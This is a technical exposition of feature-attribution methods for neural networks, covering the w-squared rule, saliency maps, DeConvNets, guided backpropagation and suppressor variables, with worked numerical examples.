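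Requiring relevance to be positive is also an assumption about the data. An input's true share is its weight times its entry in the pattern, and this product can be negative. Suppose channel 1 contains three times the brain signal and channel 2 contains twice the signal, so that x1 = 3s + d and x2 = 2s + d, and the filter is still (1, −1). For s = 2, the true relevances are 6 and −4, because the signal in channel 2 lowers the output. A rule that forbids negative relevance cannot produce these values. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this assumption, stating that a positive heatmap presupposes that the model contains no contradictory evidence.

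### The nearest root and the data

Montavon and colleagues chose the search direction according to the input domain, the set of values that the inputs may take. If any real number is allowed, the nearest root is always available, and it seems a natural reference because it changes the input as little as possible. Kindermans and colleagues objected in 2016 that the direction should come from how the data vary with the detected quantity. Both groups wanted something similar. In the building illustration, the ideal root point removes the building and leaves everything else unchanged, so it keeps only the distractor.

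The shortest step that removes the signal can also change a channel that contains none. In the two-channel example, the step from (7, 5) to (6, 6) is about 1.4 units long, and the step to (5, 5) is 2 units long. The shorter step removes the brain signal but also raises the heartbeat channel, which contained no signal, from 5 to 6.

The nearest root can also be an input that would practically never occur. If the heartbeat is faint, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best filter is still (1, −1). For a brain signal of 2 and a heartbeat of 0.1, the readings are (2.1, 0.1), and the nearest root is (1.1, 1.1), a recording with a heartbeat 11 standard deviations above its average. The root along the true pattern, (0.1, 0.1), is an ordinary recording without a brain signal.

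The problem is that the w-squared rule finds the nearest root by Euclidean distance, which treats a change of one unit as equally large in every direction, even if the data rarely vary that way. Measuring distance in standard deviations of the data, with correlations taken into account, puts the nearest root in the direction Σw, which is the direction of the pattern in Haufe's formula. Choosing the nearest root is therefore sensible once the covariance of the data defines the distance. The w-squared rule is the special case in which the data vary equally in all directions.

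Images pose a further problem because pixel values are bounded. If a pixel is already as dark as possible and has a positive weight, moving along w would make it darker still. Montavon and colleagues recognised this and marked the w-squared rule as unsuitable for non-negative or bounded inputs. They proposed the z+ and box rules, which keep the root point within the permitted range. However, a point within that range need not resemble real data, since a picture of random pixels is also in range.

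### The digit-pair test

Montavon and colleagues tested the w-squared rule on 28 × 56 pixel images, each showing a pair of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. It had 400 hidden ReLU neurons whose outputs were summed. The targets were 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 otherwise, so all positive examples had roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute.

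The test compared four methods: deep Taylor decomposition with the w-squared rule, deep Taylor decomposition with the box rule, squared gradients, and a direct search for the whole network's nearest root. All four placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. Montavon and colleagues described the w-squared heatmaps as blurred and not perfectly aligned with the data. The box rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but complete and well aligned.

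The poor alignment may arise because a hidden neuron's shares under the w-squared rule depend only on its weights, so they are the same for every image. The heatmap is a mixture of 400 fixed pictures of squared weights, and the input affects only how much of each picture is included. A given neuron assigns equal relevance to a dark pixel and a bright one if their weights are equal. In the supplement to their paper, Montavon and colleagues mention that fixed shares save computation, since a program can calculate them once and reuse them for many heatmaps. The box rule's shares depend on the pixel values, which helps the heatmap follow the strokes of the digit.

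The comparison is weak evidence about the gradient direction. Montavon and colleagues judged alignment by eye. Their quantitative tests checked only whether the relevances added up to the output and whether any were negative, and both rules pass those tests by construction. The task was also a fairly easy test of the gradient direction because the two digits stood side by side, whereas in the two-channel example the distractor contaminates the channel that contains the signal.

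Montavon and colleagues used the box rule at the pixels and the z+ rule in the layers above for their other experiments, which covered a network with two hidden stages and the large image classifiers CaffeNet and GoogleNet. They restricted the w-squared rule to the first layer because the method can decompose a hidden neuron's relevance further only if that relevance is the neuron's activation times a nearly constant positive factor. The z+ rule produces relevances of this form, but the w-squared rule can give relevance to a neuron whose activation is zero. For example, with weights (2, −3, 1) and inputs (4, 1, 0), the output is 5, and the inactive third input gets a relevance of 5/14. The active-neuron w-squared rule avoids this problem.

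### Root points in deep networks

Even the right direction does not guarantee a valid decomposition in a network with several layers. Sixt and Landgraf examined the theory without assuming any particular propagation rule. They start from the fact that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only within a linear region, a connected set of inputs with the same gradient. If the path to the root point switches a neuron on or off, the gradient changes, and the expansion can be wrong by any amount.

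Sixt and Landgraf proved that expanding layer by layer, which was supposed to make root points easier to find, does not enlarge the set of valid ones. At every layer, a valid root point must still lie in the region where the network from that layer to the output is linear. These regions can be very small, because their number can grow exponentially with depth.

If the root points stay constant as the input varies within each linear region, the relevances reduce to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root, plus the relevance at the root. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input, so the intermediate steps add nothing to an ordinary gradient calculation.

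The roots of the w-squared rule move with the input, since each one is the input minus a multiple of w, so the formula for the relevances in the layer below also contains the rate at which the root moves. The theory sets no limit on this rate. Sixt and Landgraf concluded that a suitable choice of roots could justify any explanation, and that deriving an explanation from deep Taylor decomposition is therefore no evidence that it is correct. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but the calculation would then accumulate higher-order derivatives, up to one order per layer.

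They also checked the root points of several rules, including the w-squared rule, in an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. Across 1,000 random inputs, every rule produced some roots at which the network's gradient differed from the gradient at the input, so those roots were in another linear region. At some roots, the network's output was the same as at the input, so those roots could not explain the output. A small random network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but not to show how often the violations matter in trained networks.

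Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, had already argued that the factor in a hidden neuron's relevance can be treated as constant because it depends on the neuron's own activation only through two nested sums over many other neurons. A change in one activation should therefore barely affect it. Sixt and Landgraf accepted that this might hold locally if the root stays in the same linear region, but pointed out that nothing in the method keeps it there.

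The 2017 tutorial also describes a practical advantage of deep Taylor decomposition over plain gradients. For a small network that computes the larger of two inputs, gradient times input gives (4, 0) at the input (4, 3.9) and (0, 4) at (3.9, 4). The explanation flips although the inputs have hardly changed. Deep Taylor decomposition with the z+ rule gives (2.05, 1.95) and (1.95, 2.05) at the same points. This smooth transition is a benefit, but a stable explanation can still be wrong. The w-squared rule would be even more stable here because it always divides the output equally between the two inputs, even at (4, 0).

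In a further experiment, Sixt and Landgraf trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects and produced z+ heatmaps for 1,000 cases. The heatmaps highlighted the object in question but looked the same for the correct answer and a wrong one, so an explanation can look right without showing what the network computed. The z+ rule passes relevance down through non-negative factors only. Over many layers, such factors tend to produce the same heatmap for every output, apart from its overall brightness. The w-squared rule also uses only non-negative factors, so applying it throughout a deep network would carry the same risk.

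For a single neuron, the w-squared rule's root point is still valid and its expansion is still exact. The only open question is whether w is the right direction, which data can settle. In a deep network, the step to the root may also cross into another linear region. This can happen with any search direction, so the problem also applies to PatternAttribution, the method by Kindermans and colleagues that learns the root point from data.

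### Where the rule is still in use

Guides and software still assign propagation rules by input domain. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommends, by default, the z+ rule for hidden layers, the box rule for pixels and the w-squared rule for real-valued inputs. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, also explains that deep Taylor decomposition needs different rules for different input ranges. His worked example, an image classified by VGG16, uses the box rule at the input.

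Current toolkits follow the same division. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* describes the w-squared rule as common in the first layer when input values are unbounded. Zennit, a PyTorch toolkit, includes both the w-squared and the box rule, and its guide presents the box rule as the usual choice for the first layer when inputs are bounded, as pixels are. Julia-XAI also offers a "flat" rule, which sets all weights to one so that every input gets an equal share. If equal shares described the data, the pattern would be large wherever the weight is small.

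The box rule has therefore largely replaced the w-squared rule for image classifiers, the original application. The w-squared rule is still the recommended rule for measurements without fixed limits, such as brain recordings.

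## What saliency maps and deconvolution networks take for granted

Unlike the w-squared rule, saliency maps and DeConvNets have no explicit formula for an assumed pattern, because neither method separates an input into signal and distractor. They only propagate values backwards through the network's weights and display the result as an image, as does guided backpropagation, a later method that combines the two. Whether these methods need the gradient-direction assumption depends on how a viewer interprets the image.

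### Three backward passes through one layer

Saliency maps and deconvolution networks (DeConvNets) differ only in how they pass values backward through ReLU layers. Simonyan and colleagues showed that a DeConvNet's step through a convolutional layer is exactly the gradient calculation, since both convolve the values from the layer above with the flipped filter. The methods also match at max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. During the forward pass, a DeConvNet records the position of each largest value in variables that Zeiler and Fergus call switches. It later sends the backward value to that position, as the gradient calculation does.

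For example, a layer of four ReLU neurons might have the input (3, 1) and be followed by an output 5hA − 2hB + 4hC − 3hD. Each method starts with the value 1 at the output, so 5, −2, 4 and −3 arrive at the four neurons.

| Neuron | Weights | Value before the ReLU | Value arriving from above | Passed by saliency map | Passed by DeConvNet | Passed by guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
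| A | (1, −1) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (1, 0) | 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 2) | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | (−1, −1) | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Result at the input | | | | (3, −5) | (1, 3) | (5, −5) |

The saliency map passes a backward value, positive or negative, if the neuron was active in the forward pass. The DeConvNet passes only positive backward values, whether or not the neuron was active, so neuron C contributes even though it was inactive. Guided backpropagation passes a value only if it is positive and the neuron was active, so only neuron A contributes.

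The last row is the sum of the passed values, each multiplied by its neuron's weights. For the saliency map this gives 5·(1, −1) − 2·(1, 0) = (3, −5), the true gradient. The original DeConvNet starts from the chosen neuron's activation instead of 1, which multiplies the whole picture by a positive constant.

Zeiler and Fergus added the backward ReLU because a layer's features are never negative and a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be either. They were therefore treating the backward values as estimates of the layer's features. In a gradient calculation, the same values are rates of change, which can be negative.

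The DeConvNet's result in the table, (1, 3), would be the same for any input, because nothing in its backward pass depends on x. In a real DeConvNet, the image affects the picture only through the pooling switches and the starting activation. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) replaced pooling layers with ordinary convolutions that move two pixels at a time. The resulting network did slightly better than its counterpart with pooling on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (9.1% errors against 9.7%), but it had no switches for a DeConvNet to use. The paper therefore introduced guided backpropagation, a variant of the DeConvNet that works for a wider range of networks. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes guided backpropagation as combining the forward and backward masks.

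### Weight vectors in place of patterns

A single linear neuron has no ReLU, so saliency maps, DeConvNets and guided backpropagation all multiply the starting value by w. For the two-channel neuron they return (1, −1), up to scale, although the brain signal lies along (1, 0). In 2017, Kindermans and colleagues' main objection to DeConvNets and guided backpropagation was that, for the simplest possible network, they show the filter rather than the pattern or the signal.

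The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues also lose the sign, because they take the absolute value of each gradient entry and, for colour images, keep the largest value across the three colour channels. The two-channel map then becomes (1, 1), so the channel that records only the heartbeat is as bright as the one with the brain signal.

In a network, each method adds up the weight vectors of many neurons. Kindermans and colleagues describe the result as a superposition of the signal directions the method assumes for each neuron. In the table, guided backpropagation returns (5, −5), which is five times the weights of neuron A. If the inputs are the two brain channels, the quantity A extracts appears in the data along (1, 0), so a picture of it should be (5, 0). In a larger network, every neuron adds an error of this kind, multiplied by its own backward value. The errors may cancel or accumulate,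 and it is impossible to tell which from the weights alone.

### Squared gradients and the w-squared rule

Squaring the gradient entries instead of taking their absolute values gives a method that Montavon and colleagues call sensitivity analysis. They showed that it is a special case of Taylor decomposition, with a reference point ξ that lies a tiny step δ down the gradient g:

ξ = x − δg

If the gradient stays constant over this step, the output splits into

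f(x) = f(ξ) + δg1² + … + δgn²

Each input receives an amount proportional to its squared gradient. For the two-channel readings (7, 5), a step of δ = 0.01 leads to (6.99, 5.01), where the output is 1.98. Each channel receives 0.01, and the remaining 1.98 is assigned to neither. Sensitivity analysis therefore doesn't conserve relevance, and only the proportions in its maps are meaningful.

If the step continues along the same line to δ = 1, it reaches (6, 6), where the output is zero, and each channel now receives a relevance of 1. The w-squared rule uses the same root point and gives the same relevances. For any single active neuron, dividing each squared gradient entry by the sum of all of them gives w_i² / (w·w), which is the share the w-squared rule assigns to input i.

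In deeper networks the two methods differ. In the toy network with gradient (3, −1), squared gradients give shares of 90% and 10%, while the w-squared rule gives equal shares. Sensitivity analysis adds the weight vectors and then squares the sum. The gradient for the second input is −2 through one hidden neuron and +1 through the other, so most of its effect cancels before the squaring. The w-squared rule squares each neuron's weights before adding, so nothing can cancel. It also counts each hidden neuron according to its share of the output.

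In the digit-pair test, Montavon and colleagues found that the squared-gradient maps were uneven, with some pixels reacting strongly and others hardly at all. The maps also had considerable values at the border of the image, where there was no information. Such border values can arise without suppressors. If a border pixel is black in every training image, its covariance with the output is zero, so its entry in the pattern is zero. Its weight acts as part of the bias and can have almost any value. The gradient entry at that pixel is still accurate, because the output would change if the pixel turned white.

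### The sensitivity reading and the signal reading

Whatever the data look like, the gradient by definition measures sensitivity, meaning which small changes to the input would alter the output. Readers need the gradient-direction assumption only if they interpret the gradient as signal, taking the bright pixels to be what the network detected.

Simonyan and colleagues first described the pixels with large gradients as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which is a description of sensitivity. Within a few lines, they also expected these pixels to coincide with the object, which is a claim about the data.

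They also tested this expectation on the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. For each image, they took the pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as examples of the object's colours and those in the bottom 30% as examples of the background's. A segmentation program then used these colours to outline the object. The error rate was 46.4%, with a network trained only on image labels. The challenge winner's system, which was also trained on marked object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%.

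Large gradients therefore tend to fall on or near the object, but this was a lenient test of the assumption. It required only enough bright pixels on the object to sample its colours, and the program discarded everything except the largest connected region. A suppressor in a corner of the picture, such as a watermark, could be bright in the saliency map and still be missing from the final outline.

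Kindermans and colleagues have classified the saliency map in two ways. In their 2016 paper, they grouped it with the DeConvNet as a method that assumes the data vary along the gradient. In their 2017 paper, they instead listed it among methods that display the function, meaning the operations a model uses to extract its output, and put the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation among methods that display the signal. The later classification better fits the definition of a saliency map, while the earlier one describes a common way of using it.

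Even the 2016 paper explains one example in terms of sensitivity. The saliency map of a handwritten four highlighted the gap at the top, between the two vertical strokes, and the space at the bottom. Kindermans and colleagues found this sensible because ink there would turn the four into a nine or an eight. The highlighted areas contained no ink, so the map would have been wrong as a picture of the detected strokes.

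Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, proposed another interpretation of the gradient that doesn't require the assumption. They imagine an extra layer that adds the same bias, set to zero, at every pixel position. A training step would change this bias in proportion to the sum of the gradients at all positions, so the gradient at each pixel is that pixel's contribution to the step. This interpretation describes how the model would learn from the image but doesn't identify which part of the image is signal.

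The DeConvNet can't avoid the assumption in a comparable way, because its stated purpose is to show the input pattern that caused an activation. Zeiler and Fergus added that the result resembles a piece of the original image, with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. This is a claim about the signal, and a transposed filter can support it only if the filter points in the direction of the pattern. They did caution that their pictures are not samples from the model, because the procedure contains no generative process. Montavon and colleagues interpreted the aim more modestly and thought that the pixel values had no defined meaning beyond forming an interpretable pattern. Under that interpretation, the DeConvNet makes no assumption about the filter's direction, but it also doesn't explain an activation.

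Zeiler and Fergus checked the DeConvNet pictures by sliding a grey square over an image and recording the activity of the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer. The activity fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the picture, and they took this as validation of the pictures in general. The result is evidence that the picture has the right location, but not that it has the right content. The check also can't distinguish a signal from a suppressor. With a brain signal of 2 and a heartbeat of −5, the two channels are (−3, −5) and the output is 2. Replacing channel 2 with its average, zero, lowers the output to −3, even though channel 2 contains no brain signal.

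### Should a suppressor get credit?

On one view, an explanation of a model should assign importance to whatever the model uses. For a linear classifier with weights w, Simonyan and colleagues wrote that "the magnitude of elements of w defines the importance of the corresponding pixels". A channel with a large weight is then important, whatever it contains. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, who developed the explanation method integrated gradients, made a similar idea into an axiom called sensitivity. If two inputs differ in a single feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must receive some importance, while a feature that the model's function doesn't depend on must receive none.

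Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, take the opposite view. They call for a statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if that feature, taken by itself, is statistically associated with the target. By this standard, a method that gives importance to a suppressor is misleading for most of the purposes people have in mind.

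The two requirements contradict each other in the two-channel example, so no method can satisfy both. The readings (7, 5) and (7, 0) differ only in channel 2 but give different outputs, 2 and 7, so the axiom requires channel 2 to receive importance. The association property rules this out because the heartbeat is independent of the brain signal.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change an input. Haufe and colleagues point out that if a model subtracts a disturbance perfectly, its output doesn't depend on that disturbance, and they question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor. If the heartbeat rises by 1, the readings go from (7, 5) to (8, 6) and the output stays at 2. If only the number recorded for channel 2 rises by 1, the output falls to 1. The gradient describes the second kind of change, which in a real recording would come from a faulty sensor rather than an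 event in the body.

Haufe and colleagues support their position with cases in which crediting a suppressor would lead to a bad decision. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model corrects for age, and an explanation that highlights age could convince a doctor that the disease depends on it. In hiring, a model may put weight on a protected attribute such as sex because the attribute predicts performance in the training data, or because the model is removing the attribute's influence from other inputs. A high importance score doesn't distinguish these two cases, though an auditor would judge them very differently.

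Haufe and colleagues also reject a common defence of methods that credit suppressors, which is that these methods pass faithfulness tests. Such tests remove the inputs that a method ranks highly and check whether the model gets worse, and removing a suppressor does make it worse. Someone who wants to know what the model needs can reasonably call this the right result. But Haufe and colleagues are right that a model's dependence on an input is not evidence that the input carries information about the target.

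The association property also has a weakness, because it considers each feature separately. In the three-input example from the first section, the label depends on the sign of s1 times s2. If s1 and s2 are independent and symmetric around zero, neither x1 nor x2 alone has any association with the label. Under the property, no credit could then go to the suppressor x3 or to the two inputs that contain the signal. Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex interactions, such as those between genes, as one purpose of explanation. To cover such interactions, the property would have to apply to groups of features.

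The positions are closer than the axioms imply. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs a list of everything the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve the developer, the regulator and the physician. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, similarly attributes the methods' failures to their use on questions they were not designed to answer. Including channel 2, as the gradient does, is correct for deciding which sensors to keep but wrong for showing where the brain signal appears.

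### Why sharp pictures are not evidence

Plain saliency maps look noisy, whereas DeConvNets and guided backpropagation produce clear outlines of animals and objects. These methods add up filters, so a result that looks like a cat might suggest that the filters point along the signal. Kindermans and colleagues cited these pictures in 2017 as a reason to test whether filters and signals coincide in trained networks. Nie, Zhang and Patel objected in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) that the linear analysis can't explain the pictures. All three methods are the same in a linear model, so the difference in clarity must come from the ReLUs.

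Nie and colleagues analysed a network with random weights, consisting of one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer. They proved that, with enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. Four filters show why: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each receiving the same positive value from the layer above. An image patch along (1, 0) activates the first two, and their sum is (2, 0). A patch along (0, 1) activates the first and third, and their sum is (0, 2). The forward ReLU selects the filters that have a positive dot product with the patch, and their components perpendicular to the patch cancel. The backward ReLU removes negative values from above, so the remaining filters are all added with positive weights. A saliency map keeps the negative values, and because the signs are random, the sum is noise.

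The filters in this network were not trained to detect anything, so they correspond to no signal. The picture is still sharp, so sharpness cannot be evidence that filters point along a signal. Guided backpropagation returns the whole input here. With many random filters and the readings (7, 5), it would return a picture close to the direction (7, 5), including the heartbeat.

A DeConvNet lacks the forward ReLU, and in the random network it also gives noise. Max-pooling changes this because the largest value in a neighbourhood almost always comes from an active neuron. The switches therefore send the backward values to active neurons and roughly replace the missing ReLU. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect match causes the odd textures in DeConvNet pictures.

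Small filters also matter. About 1,000 filters covering 3 × 3 colour pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1, whereas a fully connected layer would need far more neurons. In experiments with a photograph of a tabby cat, 64 convolutional filters gave a better picture than 70,000 fully connected neurons on a reduced version.

Trained networks recover the image only partially. Nie and colleagues explain that the first layers mostly respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the picture resembles a line drawing. They tested this on VGG16:

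- Across 10,000 ImageNet images, the pictures for two randomly chosen classes differed much less for the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation than for the saliency map.
- After a tiny adversarial perturbation, the network mistook a panda for a busby (a fur hat). The saliency map changed considerably, but the other two pictures stayed almost the same.
- With trained convolutional layers, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture whether the final layers had trained or random weights.

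The last result is the most damaging for an explanation of the network's decision, because the final layers turn the features into a class. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) examines this insensitivity to later layers in a wider range of methods. It attributes the problem to convergence, meaning that the results for different outputs become more alike as a modified backward pass goes through more layers, and it introduces a measure of this convergence. Methods that use the unmodified gradient do not converge, though they may have other faults.

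A small network with three layers of two ReLU neurons each illustrates the effect. In every layer, the two neurons have weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). The score for class A is the first neuron of the last layer minus the second, and the score for class B is the reverse. When both readings are positive, every neuron is active and the score for A is exactly x1 − x2, the brain signal from the two-channel neuron example. The DeConvNet and guided backpropagation give identical results here because no neuron is switched off.

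| Point in the backward pass | Saliency map, class A | Saliency map, class B | Both modified passes, class A | Both modified passes, class B | Cosine between classes, modified passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the output's ReLU step | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| One layer down | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| Two layers down | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.98 |
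| At the input | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

The backward ReLU removes the negative value at the top, and with it the subtraction that separates the classes. As a result, two exactly opposite scores produce almost the same picture. That picture lies close to (1, 1), the direction of the heartbeat, and matches neither the filter (1, −1) nor the pattern (1, 0). Even if the modified passes assume that each neuron's weights are its pattern, their result for a whole network can differ completely from the gradient as well as from the pattern.

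Nie and colleagues concluded that the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation are in principle unrelated to a network's decisions. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence for trained networks. Their proof covers random weights, and they extend it to trained networks partly on the basis of the similar weight distributions of two neurons in VGG16. Their tests also concern class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus mainly used DeConvNets to look at single features in the middle of a network, where the results have fewer layers in which to converge.

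The contrast with saliency maps is less firm than it looks in the figures. The distance between saliency maps for different classes was also large in a VGG16 with random weights, which had learned no classes, so a large distance can be due to noise alone. Rebuffi and colleagues cite earlier work that found all three methods insensitive to the class. The findings may differ because a map of absolute values can highlight the same places for two classes even when the signed gradients are quite different.

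Later work accepts the observations but disputes the explanation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) criticises the earlier theories for describing known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes that the pictures represent the input information the network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. Even if this is right, the pictures would not isolate the signal, because a network that cancels a distractor also uses information about the distractor. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still cites guided backpropagation as the example of how modified propagation rules lead to failed sanity checks, which test whether an explanation changes when the network's weights do.

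## Restricting propagation to active neurons

Montavon and colleagues did not use the w-squared rule in hidden layers, where it can give relevance to inactive neurons. In 2016 Kindermans and colleagues argued that their active-neuron version, which passes relevance only to inputs with non-zero activation, is suitable for the whole network. This version removes inactive neurons from the explanation, but it does not separate signal from distractor among the neurons that remain.

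### Deriving the rule

Let m be the masked filter, a copy of w with a zero wherever the input is zero:

m_i = w_i if x_i ≠ 0, and m_i = 0 if x_i = 0

The active-neuron rule searches for the root point along m instead of w. For a general search direction v, the step to the root is R v / (v·w). With v = m, the product m·w adds up the squared weights of the active inputs only, so it equals m·m. The root point and the relevances are therefore

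x̃ = x − R m / (m·m)

R_i = R · m_i² / (m·m)

The point x̃ is still a root because the neuron's output is R at x and the step lowers it by R (w·m) / (m·m), which equals R since w·m = m·m. The shares add up to 1 and none is negative, so the rule keeps conservation and positivity. x̃ is the root nearest to x among the points that leave the silent inputs at zero.

The formula is undefined if no active input has a non-zero weight, because m·m is then zero. Such a neuron can fire only if its bias is positive.

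### A neuron with one silent input

Suppose a neuron receives x = (2, 1, 0) from a ReLU layer and has the weights w = (1, −1, 2), so its output is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1. The first two inputs are s + d and d from the two-channel example, with s = d = 1. The third is 0 because it comes from a neuron that detects a feature absent from this image.

| | Search direction | Assumed pattern | Root point | Relevance |
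|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain w-squared rule | (1, −1, 2) | (1/6, −1/6, 1/3) | (1.83, 1.17, −0.33) | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Active-neuron w-squared rule | (1, −1, 0) | (1/2, −1/2, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| True signal | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |

The plain rule gives two thirds of the relevance to a neuron that contributed nothing. The rule's root point has a third activation of −0.33, which no ReLU can produce. In a deep network, two thirds of the output would also never reach the pixels. Kindermans and colleagues noted in 2017 that an inactive ReLU stops the redistribution, just as it stops the gradient. The mask gives the inactive neuron no relevance, so none is lost there.

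The distractor error remains because the weights of inputs 1 and 2 have the same square, so the two inputs still receive equal relevance. The distractor's share grows from 1/6 to 1/2 because the mask redistributes the silent neuron's relevance to the remaining inputs. The explanation still improves overall, as the sum of the absolute errors of the three relevances falls from 1.67 under the plain rule to 1 under the active-neuron rule.

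If d is zero, the input is (1, 0, 0) and the active-neuron rule correctly assigns all the relevance to input 1. So the mask removes the distractor error in this case, where there is no distractor to cancel.

### The changed assumption

The assumed pattern is now m / (m·m), which means that the feature is assumed to lie along the gradient within the subspace of the currently active inputs. The pattern therefore varies between data points. In the example, it is (1/2, −1/2, 0) when input 3 is inactive and (1/6, −1/6, 1/3) when input 3 is active. This fits poorly with the generative model in the same paper, where the whole data set shares one pattern.

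The assumption makes more sense if we treat all data points with the same active inputs as a separate data set. A silent input doesn't vary within such a group, so its covariance with the output is zero, and Haufe's formula gives it a pattern entry of zero, as the mask does. For the active inputs, the formula uses their covariance within the group, so the masked filter has the right direction only if it is an eigenvector of that covariance matrix.

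If s and d in the example are independent and never negative, then whenever input 3 is silent, the output is s, which covaries with input 1 but not with input 2. The pattern for this group is therefore (1, 0, 0), not (1/2, −1/2, 0). The mask makes the covariance correction for inputs that don't vary, but not for distractors.

### Root points outside the ReLU range

Active inputs can still become negative when inactive ones are held at zero. With x = (0.1, 1, 0) and w = (2, 0.5, 1), the output is 0.7. The masked filter is m = (2, 0.5, 0), with m·m = 4.25, so the root point is x − (0.7/4.25)m, or about (−0.23, 0.92, 0). A ReLU layer can't produce this point because its first component is negative.

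The same failure appears in the relevances, where input 1 contributes 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the output but receives a relevance of 0.66. In general, the step changes input i by R_i / w_i, so a positively weighted input falls below zero exactly when its relevance exceeds its contribution w_i x_i. This happens to weakly active inputs with large weights. The z+ rule avoids it because its search segment stays within the non-negative range.

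### Information in a silent input

An input can be informative because it is inactive. For example, suppose a neuron with weights (1, 1, −2) receives three pixels of a handwritten digit: the left stroke, the right stroke and the gap between them at the top. It outputs 2 for a four, whose pixels are (1, 1, 0), and 0 for a nine, whose pixels are (1, 1, 1). For the four, the active-neuron rule gives each stroke a relevance of 1 and the gap a relevance of 0, even though both digits contain the strokes. If fours and nines are equally common, only the gap covaries with the output. The pattern is then (0, 0, −1/2), so the gap should receive all of the relevance.

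Among images where the gap is empty, the gap doesn't vary, so it seems irrelevant. It matters only when these images are compared with ones that have ink in the gap, and the mask rules out that comparison.

### What counts as zero

After a ReLU, zero means that the neuron did not fire, but the meaning of a zero pixel depends on how the images are coded. Kindermans and colleagues scaled their images to between 0 and 1, so black was zero. In the digit-pair test, Montavon and colleagues coded black as −0.5 and white as 1.5, so every black pixel would have counted as active. A network can adjust its biases to compute the same outputs after such a shift, but the mask would change, and so would the explanation.

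Adding normally distributed noise to an image has a similar effect, because practically no pixel is exactly zero afterwards. Unless negative values are then clipped to zero, the mask excludes nothing at the input, and the rule reduces to the plain w-squared rule there. The ReLUs in the hidden layers still produce exact zeros, so the mask still excludes inactive neurons in those layers.

The sharp boundary at zero also makes the explanation jump. In the three-input example, raising input 3 from 0 to 0.01 changes the output only from 1 to 1.02, but the relevances go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.17, 0.17, 0.68). In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues asked that nearly equivalent data points have nearly equivalent explanations. They proposed measuring violations by the largest change in relevance relative to the distance between two inputs. This ratio is 134 for the pair above and over 1,300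 if input 3 rises by only 0.001, and it grows without limit as the rise shrinks. The plain rule has no such jump because its shares are fixed.

The jump also weakens the case for using the rule in hidden layers, where a neuron's relevance should be its activation times a nearly constant factor. For input 3, that factor is 2 when the activation is 1 and 68 when it is 0.01. The mask makes the relevance zero at zero activation, as required, but just above zero the relevance is far out of proportion to the activation.

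### The bias as an input

Kindermans and colleagues treat the bias as an input that is always 1, so the mask never excludes it and it receives a share of the relevance. If the neuron in the example has a bias of 1, its output is 2, and the two active inputs and the bias each receive 0.67. A third of the output is then assigned to the bias, which isn't part of the image. The root point also sets the bias input to 0.33, although it is 1 by definition.

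A negative bias also receives a share of the relevance, because the rule squares it. With a bias of −0.5, the output is 0.5, and the bias receives 11% of that as positive relevance even though it lowered the output.

Other versions of the method treat biases differently. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative and gave them no relevance. When they applied the method to existing image classifiers with positive biases, they let those biases absorb relevance. Learned patterns avoid the problem because, as Kindermans and colleagues pointed out in 2017, a constant doesn't covary with the output, so its pattern entry is zero.

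### The mask compared with ReLU gates

Saliency maps, DeConvNets and guided backpropagation also filter the backward signal at each ReLU. In the three-input example, a backward pass starting with 1 at the output sends 1, −1 and 2 to the three neurons below. The table shows which of these values each method keeps.

| Method | Neuron 1 (active) | Neuron 2 (active) | Neuron 3 (silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
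| Saliency map | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| DeConvNet | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active-neuron w-squared rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The saliency map's values are the masked filter. A ReLU's output is non-zero exactly when its forward input is positive, so the mask blocks the same hidden neurons as the gate in the gradient. Ordinary backpropagation already has this gate, and the mask adds it to the w-squared rule.

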